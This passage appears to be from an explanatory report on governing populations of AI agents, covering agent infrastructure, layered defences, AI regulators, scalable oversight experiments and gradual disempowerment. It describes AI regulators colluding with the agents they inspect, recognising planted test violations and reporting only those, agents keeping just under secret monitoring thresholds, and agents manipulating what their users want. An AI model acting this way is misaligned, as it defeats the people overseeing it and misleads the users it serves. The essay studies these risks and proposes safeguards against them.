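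A legislature could avoid counting agents by giving all AIs together a fixed share of its seats. People would then have to decide how large the share should be, and AIs would have a strong incentive to press for more. Denying AIs the vote wouldn't keep them out of politics, since an agent that persuades better than champion debaters could influence thousands of human voters.

### Obeying the law and rewriting it

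Even agents that obeyed every law might do great harm, because legislators wrote those laws for people and human organisations. Kolt worries that billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. Tacit collusion over rents would be one example.

Legislators could pass new laws to address such problems, but agents may help to write them. An agent that drafted or enforced the rules on cryptocurrency might make them lenient so that it and other agents could trade more freely. People may also invite AIs to help write the rules that govern AIs. Several Claude models helped Anthropic write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, and in many cases wrote the first draft. This document is not a law, and at the start of 2026 its list of absolute limits did not include obeying the law.

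Using one AI to check another's legal work may not help much. Only a few companies make the best models, so the agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it in court could be versions of the same model. Both might then have the same bias, and the agent in court would fail to detect it in the draft.

Legal recognition helped companies become powerful, and some have used that power to change the law in their own favour. Kolt warns that AIs with broad rights could do the same. But people could lose control of the law even if AIs had no rights, because laws that agents write for other agents may become too complicated for people to follow. A tenant facing eviction might still have the right to appeal, but be unable to understand the judgment without asking another AI to explain it.

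## What institutions could govern a large population of agents?

Most proposals would build rules into the systems agents use, such as marketplaces, payment systems and public registers, so that nobody has to supervise billions of agents individually. Agents can already exchange messages and make payments across the internet, but there is no common register of their owners and no quick way to settle disputes between companies. Nobody has yet tried a full set of these institutions on capable agents.

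### Why not govern each agent separately?

Developers shape an agent's behaviour largely by training it on people's judgements of its answers. This may not be enough to govern a large population of agents, because agents with good values can lose out to agents with worse ones, or produce bad results together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare this training to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it cannot work for billions of agents. Their argument is weaker, because a developer who corrects one model corrects every copy of it.

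In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and bring home a catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. A harbourmaster who could fine the ten would help, whereas giving the ninety better values would not.

A population can also arrive at terms that no member chose. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used programs that set prices by tracking each other's, and the price of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, reached $23,698,655.93. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, uses the case to show how quickly automated markets can go wrong. Each seller had authorised a program, but neither had wanted that price, and an inspector who examined only one program might have found nothing wrong.

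People usually keep human agents loyal through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that all three may fail when AI agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale that people cannot match.

Evans and colleagues would rely more on roles. A courtroom works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined duties, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a marketplace could let any agent sell if the agent proved who owned it, left a deposit and accepted the marketplace's dispute procedure. These rules would bind even agents whose values nobody had checked. Training would still matter, because an agent with bad values could abuse a well-defined role, as a corrupt judge can.

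### Identity, records and remedies

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes agent infrastructure as shared technical systems outside the agents that shape how the agents interact. The paper compares training an agent to teaching someone to drive. Roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which work on good and bad drivers alike, and agent infrastructure plays the same role for AI.

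The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that governing people or organisations requires ways to identify them, track what they do and respond to it. Chan and colleagues would start by linking each agent to a person or company that the law already recognises, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name confidential and release it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, linking it to any helpers it started. Certificates attached to the ID could state which tools the agent can use or how it handles confidential information.

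The link to a human matters because the law has long relied on one. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

Some owners will not register their agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace these owners. An investigator exposes the agent to a distinctive phrase, called a canary, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its records for that phrase. In tests on real agents, this worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who were trying to hide, the researchers used canaries that survive paraphrasing, so that filtering them out also makes the agent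 worse at its job. The method requires a company with records to search, so it would not find an owner who runs a freely available model on a private computer.

Other infrastructure would work while agents interact. A website could give agents a separate entrance and close it during an attack without locking out human customers. An oversight layer would detect when an agent needed help or was about to do something risky, and let a person step in. Escrow, in which a neutral party holds money until both sides keep their promises, would let agents make credible commitments.

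After a failure, agents and people could file incident reports, and a rollback system could undo some of the damage, such as a fraudulent bank payment but not an injury caused by a robot. Chan and colleagues warn that users who can easily undo their agents' mistakes may take less care to prevent them. Insurance that makes users pay part of the cost would reduce that problem.

### A partly separate economy

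*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving agents a partly separate economy, or sandbox. Agents would trade with one another in digital markets, perhaps using their own currency, and people would control the flow of money and information into the human economy. If a chain of pricing errors made the agents' currency collapse, the authorities could block its exchange for pounds before the losses reached people's pensions.

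A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its agents could not do anything for people outside it, such as buy their electricity. But every connection to the outside can also spread a crisis, and no single company or government controls how many connections there are. A bank that refuses to deal with agent markets achieves little if its competitors connect to them, so Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to end up in the ordinary economy unless people coordinate to prevent it.

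A separate currency could also give people a more equal start. Every user would receive the same amount, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an envy test for auctions like this. The result passes if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid better even with equal budgets, and that the system would need some other way to include people who have no agent.

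### Layers of defence

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, worry that many limited agents could combine into a system as capable as a general-purpose AI without anyone noticing. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they propose four layers of defence against this and more ordinary failures.

The market's own rules would form one layer of governance. An agent would have to post a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee for making the database harder for others to search. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged, as they already do on stock exchanges when prices fall sharply.

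Another layer sets minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to switch it off. A third consists of monitors, both human and automated, who look for collusion or sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do. Some of their thresholds would be secret, because an agent that knew trading would stop at 1,000 transactions a second could keep to 999. The law, insurers and international agreements would operate outside these layers. An insurer could charge more for a risky agent, or refuse to cover it and so keep it out of any market that required insurance.

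The layers back one another up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if every layer relies on the same AI model, an attack that deceives the model in one layer may deceive it in the others, and as many as one attack in ten could get through. Tomašev and colleagues state that the layers must fail independently, but this would be hard to achieve while a few companies make the best models.

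### Sixteen institutions

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, starts from sociology instead of security. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that every lasting society had to perform four functions. Ruan uses them to derive sixteen institutions that a society of agents should develop:

| What the society must do | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Obtain and use resources | Investment, production, enterprise, and lasting economic commitments |
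| Choose common goals and pursue them | Administration, an executive, a legislature, and a source of legitimate authority |
| Hold its members together and settle conflicts | Representation of interests, citizenship and enforcement, courts, and shared norms |
| Preserve its values | Education and culture, upbringing, moral community, and ultimate values |

The institution for production, for example, would check new skills before agents could install them. One attack on users of OpenClaw, the agent software behind most of Moltbook, spread 1,184 malicious skills. For software, upbringing roughly means shaping an agent's values before release and keeping them stable afterwards.

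Ruan divided each of 16 institutions into four functions and looked for public evidence of these 64 functions in the network of services around OpenClaw. At most 19% were present. Developers had built many technical systems, but Ruan found nothing that coordinated the institutions. Without such coordination, a court could find an agent guilty of fraud and the body that certified the agent might never hear about the case.

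The 19% figure is less exact than it looks, because it counts a missing court the same as a missing source of cultural education. Another sociologist might have produced a different list, and Ruan describes this one as a way of organising the problem rather than a claim that evidence could refute. Parsons also assumed that societies tend to hold together, whereas some agents may treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. The list is still useful for noticing gaps, since a market with excellent payment systems may have nobody to decide what its rules are for.

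### A city buys electricity

A hypothetical purchase shows how these proposals would fit together. The prices and times are assumptions.

A city needs 7,200 megawatt-hours of electricity for January. Its agent bargains with twelve suppliers' agents and accepts Brightwater's offer of £80 per megawatt-hour. Brightwater posts a bond of £80,000 but stops delivering after twenty days. The trams keep running because the grid operator balances supply across the network, but the city has to buy the remaining 2,400 megawatt-hours elsewhere at £120 each, which costs it an extra £96,000.

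Brightwater's agent blames a grid fault, which the contract would excuse. An AI judge checks the grid operator's records, finds no fault and rules for the city. Brightwater appeals to a human arbitrator and loses. The escrow company then pays the city the £80,000 bond, and the city sues Brightwater for the remaining £16,000.

| Step | Who decides | How else a person could intervene | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
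| Set limits on price, risk and spending | The city council | Voters can object | Two weeks |
| Check each supplier's owner, certificates and record | Software | Staff at the register can suspend an ID | Two seconds |
| Bargain with the suppliers | The agents | A city officer can stop the talks | 40 seconds |
| Approve the contract | The city officer | A senior officer can overrule the decision | One hour |
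| Place Brightwater's bond in escrow | Software | The escrow company's staff can reject it | Five seconds |
| Notice the default and buy replacement power | Software and the city's agent | The officer can cancel, and market staff can pause trading | Five minutes |
| Rule on the dispute | An AI judge | Either side can appeal to a person | Ten minutes |
| Hear the appeal | A human arbitrator | A court can review the procedure | Three weeks |
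| Recover the last £16,000 | A human judge | Lawyers for the city and Brightwater can settle | Six months |
| Decide whether Brightwater may keep trading | A human regulator | Brightwater can challenge a ban in court | Two months |

People make the decisions at the beginning and the end, while machines handle most of what happens in between. The officer who approves the contract is the only person who has to act during the purchase, and that check may be weak. In an hour, the officer can confirm the price and the spending limit, but cannot read thousands of messages and judge whether the agent missed a better deal. Chan and colleagues also note that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough, and may ignore warnings that come too often. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. The council's limits may protect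 the city better because the council sets them before any bargaining begins.

Suppliers may also charge more to keep an offer open for the hour the officer has to review it, so a neighbouring city that skipped human approval could get cheaper power. If Brightwater supplied fifty cities, all their agents would look for replacement power at the same moment and push the price up. A circuit breaker could pause the market for fifteen minutes while the grid operator supplied power at a fixed price, giving staff time to find out what had happened.

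Tacit collusion would be much harder to deal with than the default. Suppose a competitive price would have been £60, but the twelve suppliers' agents had all learned to keep prices at £80. Even if Brightwater delivered every megawatt-hour, the city would overpay by £144,000, more than it lost from the default. Every step in the table would work as intended, and nobody would have a reason to complain. To detect the collusion, a regulator would need to compare prices and costs across many cities and have the legal power to collect that data.

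### What exists in 2026

Ruan compares several sets of rules that apply to agents in 2026. The EU's AI Act is law and includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty for the states that ratify it. Singapore has published a model framework for AI agents, and researchers at Berkeley have published a guide to managing their risks. The American standards agency NIST has started an initiative on agent standards.

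These frameworks work best when a company runs its own agents and can be held accountable for them. Some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal, but an agent on the open internet may hire another agent whose owner lives abroad. Ruan argues that a network that followed all five frameworks would still have no way to make its institutions work together.

The technical parts have developed faster than the institutions. The table compares what the electricity purchase needs with what Ruan and Chan and colleagues describe.

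| What the purchase needs | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Shared protocols, including Google's Agent2Agent, released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners | Assurance that competing systems will work together |
| Payments | x402, a system for small payments between agents, backed by Coinbase, Google and Visa among others | A general way to undo agents' mistakes |
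| Proof of ownership | Logins for particular services, and experimental tracing | An ID that services everywhere recognise |
| Certificates | Technology for signed statements that the issuer can withdraw | Trusted bodies that certify agents' conduct |
| Bonds | Escrow services and contracts that software carries out | A general rule about when agents must leave a bond |
| Supervision | Approval steps in some agent software | Agreement on which decisions need a person |
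| Dispute settlement | Human courts and arbitrators | AI judges with a proven record, and a right of appeal from them |

A city could set up a limited version of the purchase now by contracting with a few known suppliers and naming a human arbitrator. It wouldn't need most of the missing parts, because everyone would already know who owned each agent. An open market would be harder, because thousands of unfamiliar agents would arrive every day and some would try to cheat.

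### Capture, collusion and escape

Institutions powerful enough to govern agents would be worth taking over. Whoever controlled the register of IDs could shut a competitor out of every market that used it. Certification can also fail in less dramatic ways. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

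The best protection is to divide the powers. Baronchelli recommends giving different powers to different institutions, as financial markets do. Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI in a labour ministry could audit companies' hiring systems, while an AI working for the courts could check the government's own systems. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026), the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida and colleagues also propose several centres of authority with people taking part in them. In the electricity market, separate organisations would run the register, the escrow accounts and the appeals, so Brightwater would have to corrupt several of them to escape punishment.

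Dividing power works better against bribery than against superhuman persuasion, because an agent that could persuade the staff at the register could probably persuade the arbitrator too.

People may need AI regulators, because human ones would be too slow. Evans and colleagues say that America's financial regulator would otherwise have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to counter collusion by AI trading systems. But an AI regulator might collude with the agents it is supposed to watch, ignoring their price-fixing in return for a later favour. Human law has a similar weakness. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even the clearest statute depends on the voluntary cooperation of police and judges.

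A government could defend against this kind of collusion by making it hard to arrange and risky to continue. It could buy its AI regulators from several developers and limit their contact with the agents they inspect. Human staff could plant fake violations to see whether the regulators reported them, and another AI could earn a reward for every real violation a regulator missed.

These measures would help most when people can check the evidence. If an AI regulator accuses twelve suppliers of fixing prices, human experts can take their time examining its case, but they have no case to examine when it reports nothing. The second AI is therefore essential, but two superhuman AIs might both see that they would gain more by cooperating. They might also recognise the fake violations and report only those. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using weaker AIs to oversee stronger ones, but say that researchers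 do not yet fully understand how safe this would be.

Agents could also leave for markets with looser rules. If bonds, insurance and inspections add £2 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, a supplier that avoids them can charge £78 when one that pays for them charges £80. Customers who look only at the price will switch to the cheaper supplier, and the others will have to cut back on these safeguards or close.

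Governments can respond by controlling access to things that agents need. The city could refuse to buy from any agent without a registered owner, and the grid operator could refuse to connect that agent's power station. Web browsers use a milder form of this pressure when they warn people about websites without secure connections. Controlling access should work well for electricity, which needs cables and land, but less well for software or legal advice, which an agent can sell from a server in any country. It would fail if agents came to trade mainly with one another.

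Tomašev and colleagues want countries to agree on basic standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. But a single worldwide system would be a more valuable target for capture, and its faults would be harder to correct. For example, the internet's system for directing traffic between networks does not check whether a network's claims about its routes are true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally took it down across the world. Networks have still been slow to adopt a safer version, partly because each gains little from switching until many others have.

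## Can people be represented by AIs more capable than they are?

People already depend on lawyers and members of parliament who know far more than they do about contracts and bills. This works tolerably well because other lawyers can recognise bad advice and voters can remove a politician. AI agents could probably represent people well in small matters, where they can easily tell afterwards whether the result was good. In larger matters, people might approve whatever their agents proposed. Even in a small trial with second-hand goods, people whose agents got them worse deals didn't seem to notice.

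### A negotiator for everybody

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost little. But finding everyone a factory affects, agreeing terms with each of them and enforcing the deal usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose one rule on everybody. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI agents to remove most of that cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

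In this account, everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their wishes in detail and advocates for them. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for any diesel lorry to use your street, and the lorry's agent either pays or finds another route. Your agent lets a neighbour who is in labour through for free. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a bloc against a polluting factory, whereas organising the residents themselves might take years.

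Krier would use money to settle issues like delivery routes, and equal votes for issues like the character of a neighbourhood. Courts would still enforce agreements, and democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights. Those starting rights matter a lot, because a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply to get cash.

Better negotiators would still bluff. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners and must pay them all the same price. Nine would accept £10,000, but the tenth wants £30,000. The tenth owner therefore sets the price for everyone, and gains by asking for £40,000 if the developer would still pay it. Krier suggests charging people a fee based on the price they say they would accept, which would discourage exaggeration. But a superhuman agent would be very good at working out how much exaggeration was still worthwhile.

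In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) hopes that agents will be people's "faithful representatives", but some users might accept less faithful ones to save effort. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, expects people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so someone might knowingly accept a slightly worse deal to free up an afternoon.

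### From mediator to stand-in

AI can also help people deliberate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and combined them to select the leading statements. The members then ranked these statements themselves, criticised the winner and ranked revised versions.

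The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Their groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen in discussions without a mediator. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, but the AI took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

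The groups had at most five members. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a thousand residents could start at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, whereas a single summary of a thousand opinions is hard to check for invented ones. Large groups may also end up with bland statements that nobody objects to.

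Some people may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, though they had not seen what such a system produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system used their contributions, even if they approve of the final statement.

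People using the Habermas Machine still wrote and voted for themselves. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write and vote for their users while they are away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins debates when it judges that it has enough information. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 after interviews, where 1 is the maximum, but the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the underlying model's views filled gaps in the agents' information about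 their users.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them each week about something their agent had done. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may never have checked them. A correction also applied only to the agent's future work, so if an agent had misrepresented its user in thirty debates, the user would have to find and fix thirty opinions.

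### Approving what you can't judge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of this problem. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options, some of which would be disastrous. If the principal finds out which option is best, she chooses it whatever the agent recommends. But if she finds out nothing, she does better to approve the agent's proposal than to pick at random. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal still has formal authority.

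Let E be the chance that the principal finds the best option, and e the chance that the agent finds its own favourite. The best option is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction of that, α (alpha). Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a town council is choosing a new bus network, and the best one would be worth 100 to the town. At first the council has a 60% chance of working out the best network itself, and its human adviser has a 50% chance of finding a plan to propose. Then an AI agent replaces the adviser. It has a 90% chance of finding a plan, but bus planning becomes so complicated that the council's own chance falls to 10%.

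| | With a human adviser | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can the council reject any plan? | Yes | Yes |
| Council chooses the best plan itself | 60% | 10% |
| Council approves the plan it is offered | 20% | 81% |
| Nobody finds a plan | 20% | 9% |
| Expected value if the adviser's or agent's favourite is worth 90 | 78 | 82.9 |
| Expected value if the adviser's or agent's favourite is worth 70 | 74 | 66.7 |

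The council keeps the same legal powers throughout, but it goes from usually making its own choice to nearly always approving someone else's. Whether the town gains depends on how closely the agent's aims match the town's. In this example, the town gains only if the agent's favourite plan is worth at least 82.

The council also has less reason to check the plans. If the favourite is worth 90, relying on the human adviser is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, so the council would gain 55 by finding the best plan itself. Relying on the AI agent is worth 81, so the council would gain only 19. If councillors sensibly stop studying bus networks, they will be worse at judging the next plan.

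Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's preferred option always benefits the principal to some degree. That might be false of an AI with unknown aims, and a council that suspected this would have to reject everything or take the risk. Aghion and Tirole also show that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's does better to withhold information, because a well-informed principal would overrule it. An agent that drew up the council's list of networks could prevent a vote on one by leaving it out, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems that draw up lists of options.

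### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

The council could use a second AI to criticise the first one's plan. Researchers have studied this idea mainly through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and the AI it oversees. It used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. Language models played four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. One was Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, with five villagers and one secret enemy. The others were debate, finding a hidden fault in code, and a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

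From the results, they estimated how likely oversight was to succeed if people built it up in stages, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, until the last system was 400 points above the first overseer. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code and 9.4% for the escape. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew. The figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

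Some details are more encouraging. Judges were more accurate when they were more capable, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. In Mafia, detection improved faster with general ability than deception did. But the games were simple, the models are now old, and Engels and colleagues calculated the success of the multi-stage chains without running them. They also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, which colluding agents would not do.

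Newer experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps a weak judge assess a stronger model's answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did about 3% worse for stronger ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports using debate with human judges, although some of its debaters were only slightly more capable than the AI judges. None of these experiments shows how well people would judge debaters far more capable than they are.

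The methods have also had little practical use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person could instead accept an agent's answer only if it passed a series of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of letting a false claim through. Such checks might confirm that a bus timetable was feasible. A claim that no better deal was available is much harder to check, because nobody can look up what another agent would have got.

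### When one side has the better agent

Researchers can rerun a negotiation with a different agent to see what that agent would have got. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They compared deals between two strong agents with deals in which one side had a weak agent. Buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2% more, or $400 on a $20,000 car. Sellers with weak agents earned 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case.

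Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. One small model went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases, and some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. No real people were involved, and the models are old. But *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that exploitative bargaining patterns persisted among the leading models of late 2025.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Each employee got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

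People represented by Haiku did worse than those represented by Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Yet participants rated both models' deals almost perfectly fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with 4 in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

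Nobody lost money, because the employees exchanged goods based only on an all-Opus run. They were also colleagues trading cheap items, and might have examined the sale of a house more closely. But Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs side by side, a comparison ordinary customers don't get, and most still gave no sign of noticing a difference.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so people represented by Haiku could not have closed the gap that way. The person giving the instructions may matter more in other settings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2025 experiment in which results still varied substantially depending on whom the agent represented.

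Involving people more closely would not necessarily help either. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained with help from an AI that advised them, coached them or acted for them. Those who kept the final say often changed or ignored its best suggestions and made worse offers as a result.

### Equal access

Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and compares them to phones, where a billionaire's is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could hand out vouchers for agents or give everyone a basic allowance of computing power. This would help a tenant who now has no adviser. But the outcome of a negotiation depends on how the two sides' agents compare. If a landlord can spend a hundred times as much on computing power, a tenant with a voucher for a decent agent may still pay more rent than they would with an equally good agent.

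*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another proposal, which is to certify agents' abilities so that people can choose to deal only with agents of a similar standard. That could work for selling a second-hand bicycle, where there are plenty of other buyers, but a tenant in a town with only one landlord has to deal with that landlord's agent, however capable it is. The same paper points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could greatly reduce it. For example, an agent that compares every shop doesn't have to accept the order in which one platform lists its products. So even if agents are unequal, they might leave most people better off than they are today.

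### Loyal to whom?

An agent has both a user and a provider, which trained it and can change it. An AI travel agent built by a booking company might favour hotels that pay commission, even while describing each one truthfully. Krier proposes that an agent serve its user alone, within limits set first by the law and then by the provider's terms. Competition is supposed to keep providers honest, because users will leave an agent that serves them badly.

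Competition between providers protects users only if they can tell how well their agents serve them. Most of Anthropic's participants couldn't, even with the results in front of them, and a biased agent would be harder to detect than a weak one because it could give convincing reasons for its choices. Switching also gets harder as an agent learns more about its user, unless the user can take that knowledge to a competitor. Competition would work better if someone else compared the agents. Consumer groups, which already compare washing machines, could give the same shopping list to twenty providers' agents and publish what each one paid. Such tests would catch an agent that overpaid for everyone, but could miss one that overpaid only for the users least likely to complain.

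### Changing what people want

An agent can please its user by getting what the user wants or by changing it. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she wants to stay in her flat. Keeping it is difficult, so over several months the agent mentions the damp, the stairs and some pleasant places further out. She moves, is satisfied and gives the agent the top rating. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α, which measures how well the agent's preferences match hers, has risen to 1, but only because she has adopted the agent's aims.

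The agent could do this without intending to. If its developer trained it to earn high ratings, it might have learned to steer people towards goals that are easy to achieve. AI systems already persuade strangers better than champion debaters do, and a personal agent would have years of conversations with its user to draw on. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that one-to-one coaching carries an extra risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

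Banning agents from influencing their users would be a mistake, because good advisers change people's minds. Deliberation is also meant to change minds, and people who send an agent in their place miss most of the arguments that might have persuaded them. But it is hard to distinguish good advice from manipulation. When a user of Habermolt edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user's view or the user has since changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. That would help with honest mistakes, but a person whose agent had manipulated them would sincerely report a change of mind.

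One safeguard would be to record what people want before their agent begins advising them. A friend or an agent from another provider could then go through the record with them before any big decision. The woman in the flat might remember why she had wanted to stay, or find that she really had changed her mind.

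## Would people keep influence once AIs do most of the work?

People could keep voting and owning property long after AIs took over most of the work, but governments and companies would have less reason to listen to them. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Law, habit and conscience matter too, but nobody knows how well institutions would serve people for those reasons alone. Economists can be more confident about pay. If AI could do every job, wages would probably become a tiny share of all income, even if they didn't fall, and most people would depend on what they owned or what a government gave them.

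### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of the worry that people could lose influence once AIs do most of the work. Its argument doesn't depend on any AI disobeying anyone.

The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people fairly well. Economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but 80,000 Hours' summary of the argument, *Gradual disempowerment*, points out that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions can't run without people. A government that neglects schools and hospitals soon has fewer skilled workers to tax. Generals need soldiers who will obey, and a television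 channel needs viewers.

AI would make companies and states need people much less. A company whose agents do the work wouldn't have to keep its staff, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies could keep running even if its population were unhealthy. Armed drones would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, unless somebody had designed them not to. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament.

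AIs may also pursue an institution's targets more ruthlessly than people do. A benefits officer under orders to cut spending may still accept a widow's form that arrives two days late. An AI that followed the same orders exactly would reject it and every other late form in the country.

People who lost influence in one part of society would then lose it elsewhere. Suppose a few companies earn most of a country's income through AI. They can pay for campaigns to relax the rules on AI, and for films and news feeds that make it seem natural for machines to run things. Voters who grew up with those films elect politicians who relax the rules further, and the companies grow again. Reversing course would hurt whoever tried it. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. Officials may find that they no longer understand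 the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they would count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence, but that the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to get it back.

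### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

People who expect wages to hold up often rely on comparative advantage, the reason the tax lawyer in an earlier example paid someone slower to prepare her tax return. The economist Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the blog Noahpinion. Suppose a unit of computing power can produce either $2,000 worth of electrical engineering or $1,000 worth of medical care, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would give up engineering worth twice as much as the care, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the human.

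But the principle sets no minimum on what people would earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the maximum, for a world where AI can do every job at some cost in computing. No employer would pay a person more than it would cost to have an AI do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes half a unit of computing, and a unit costs $2, the most that person can earn is $1 an hour:

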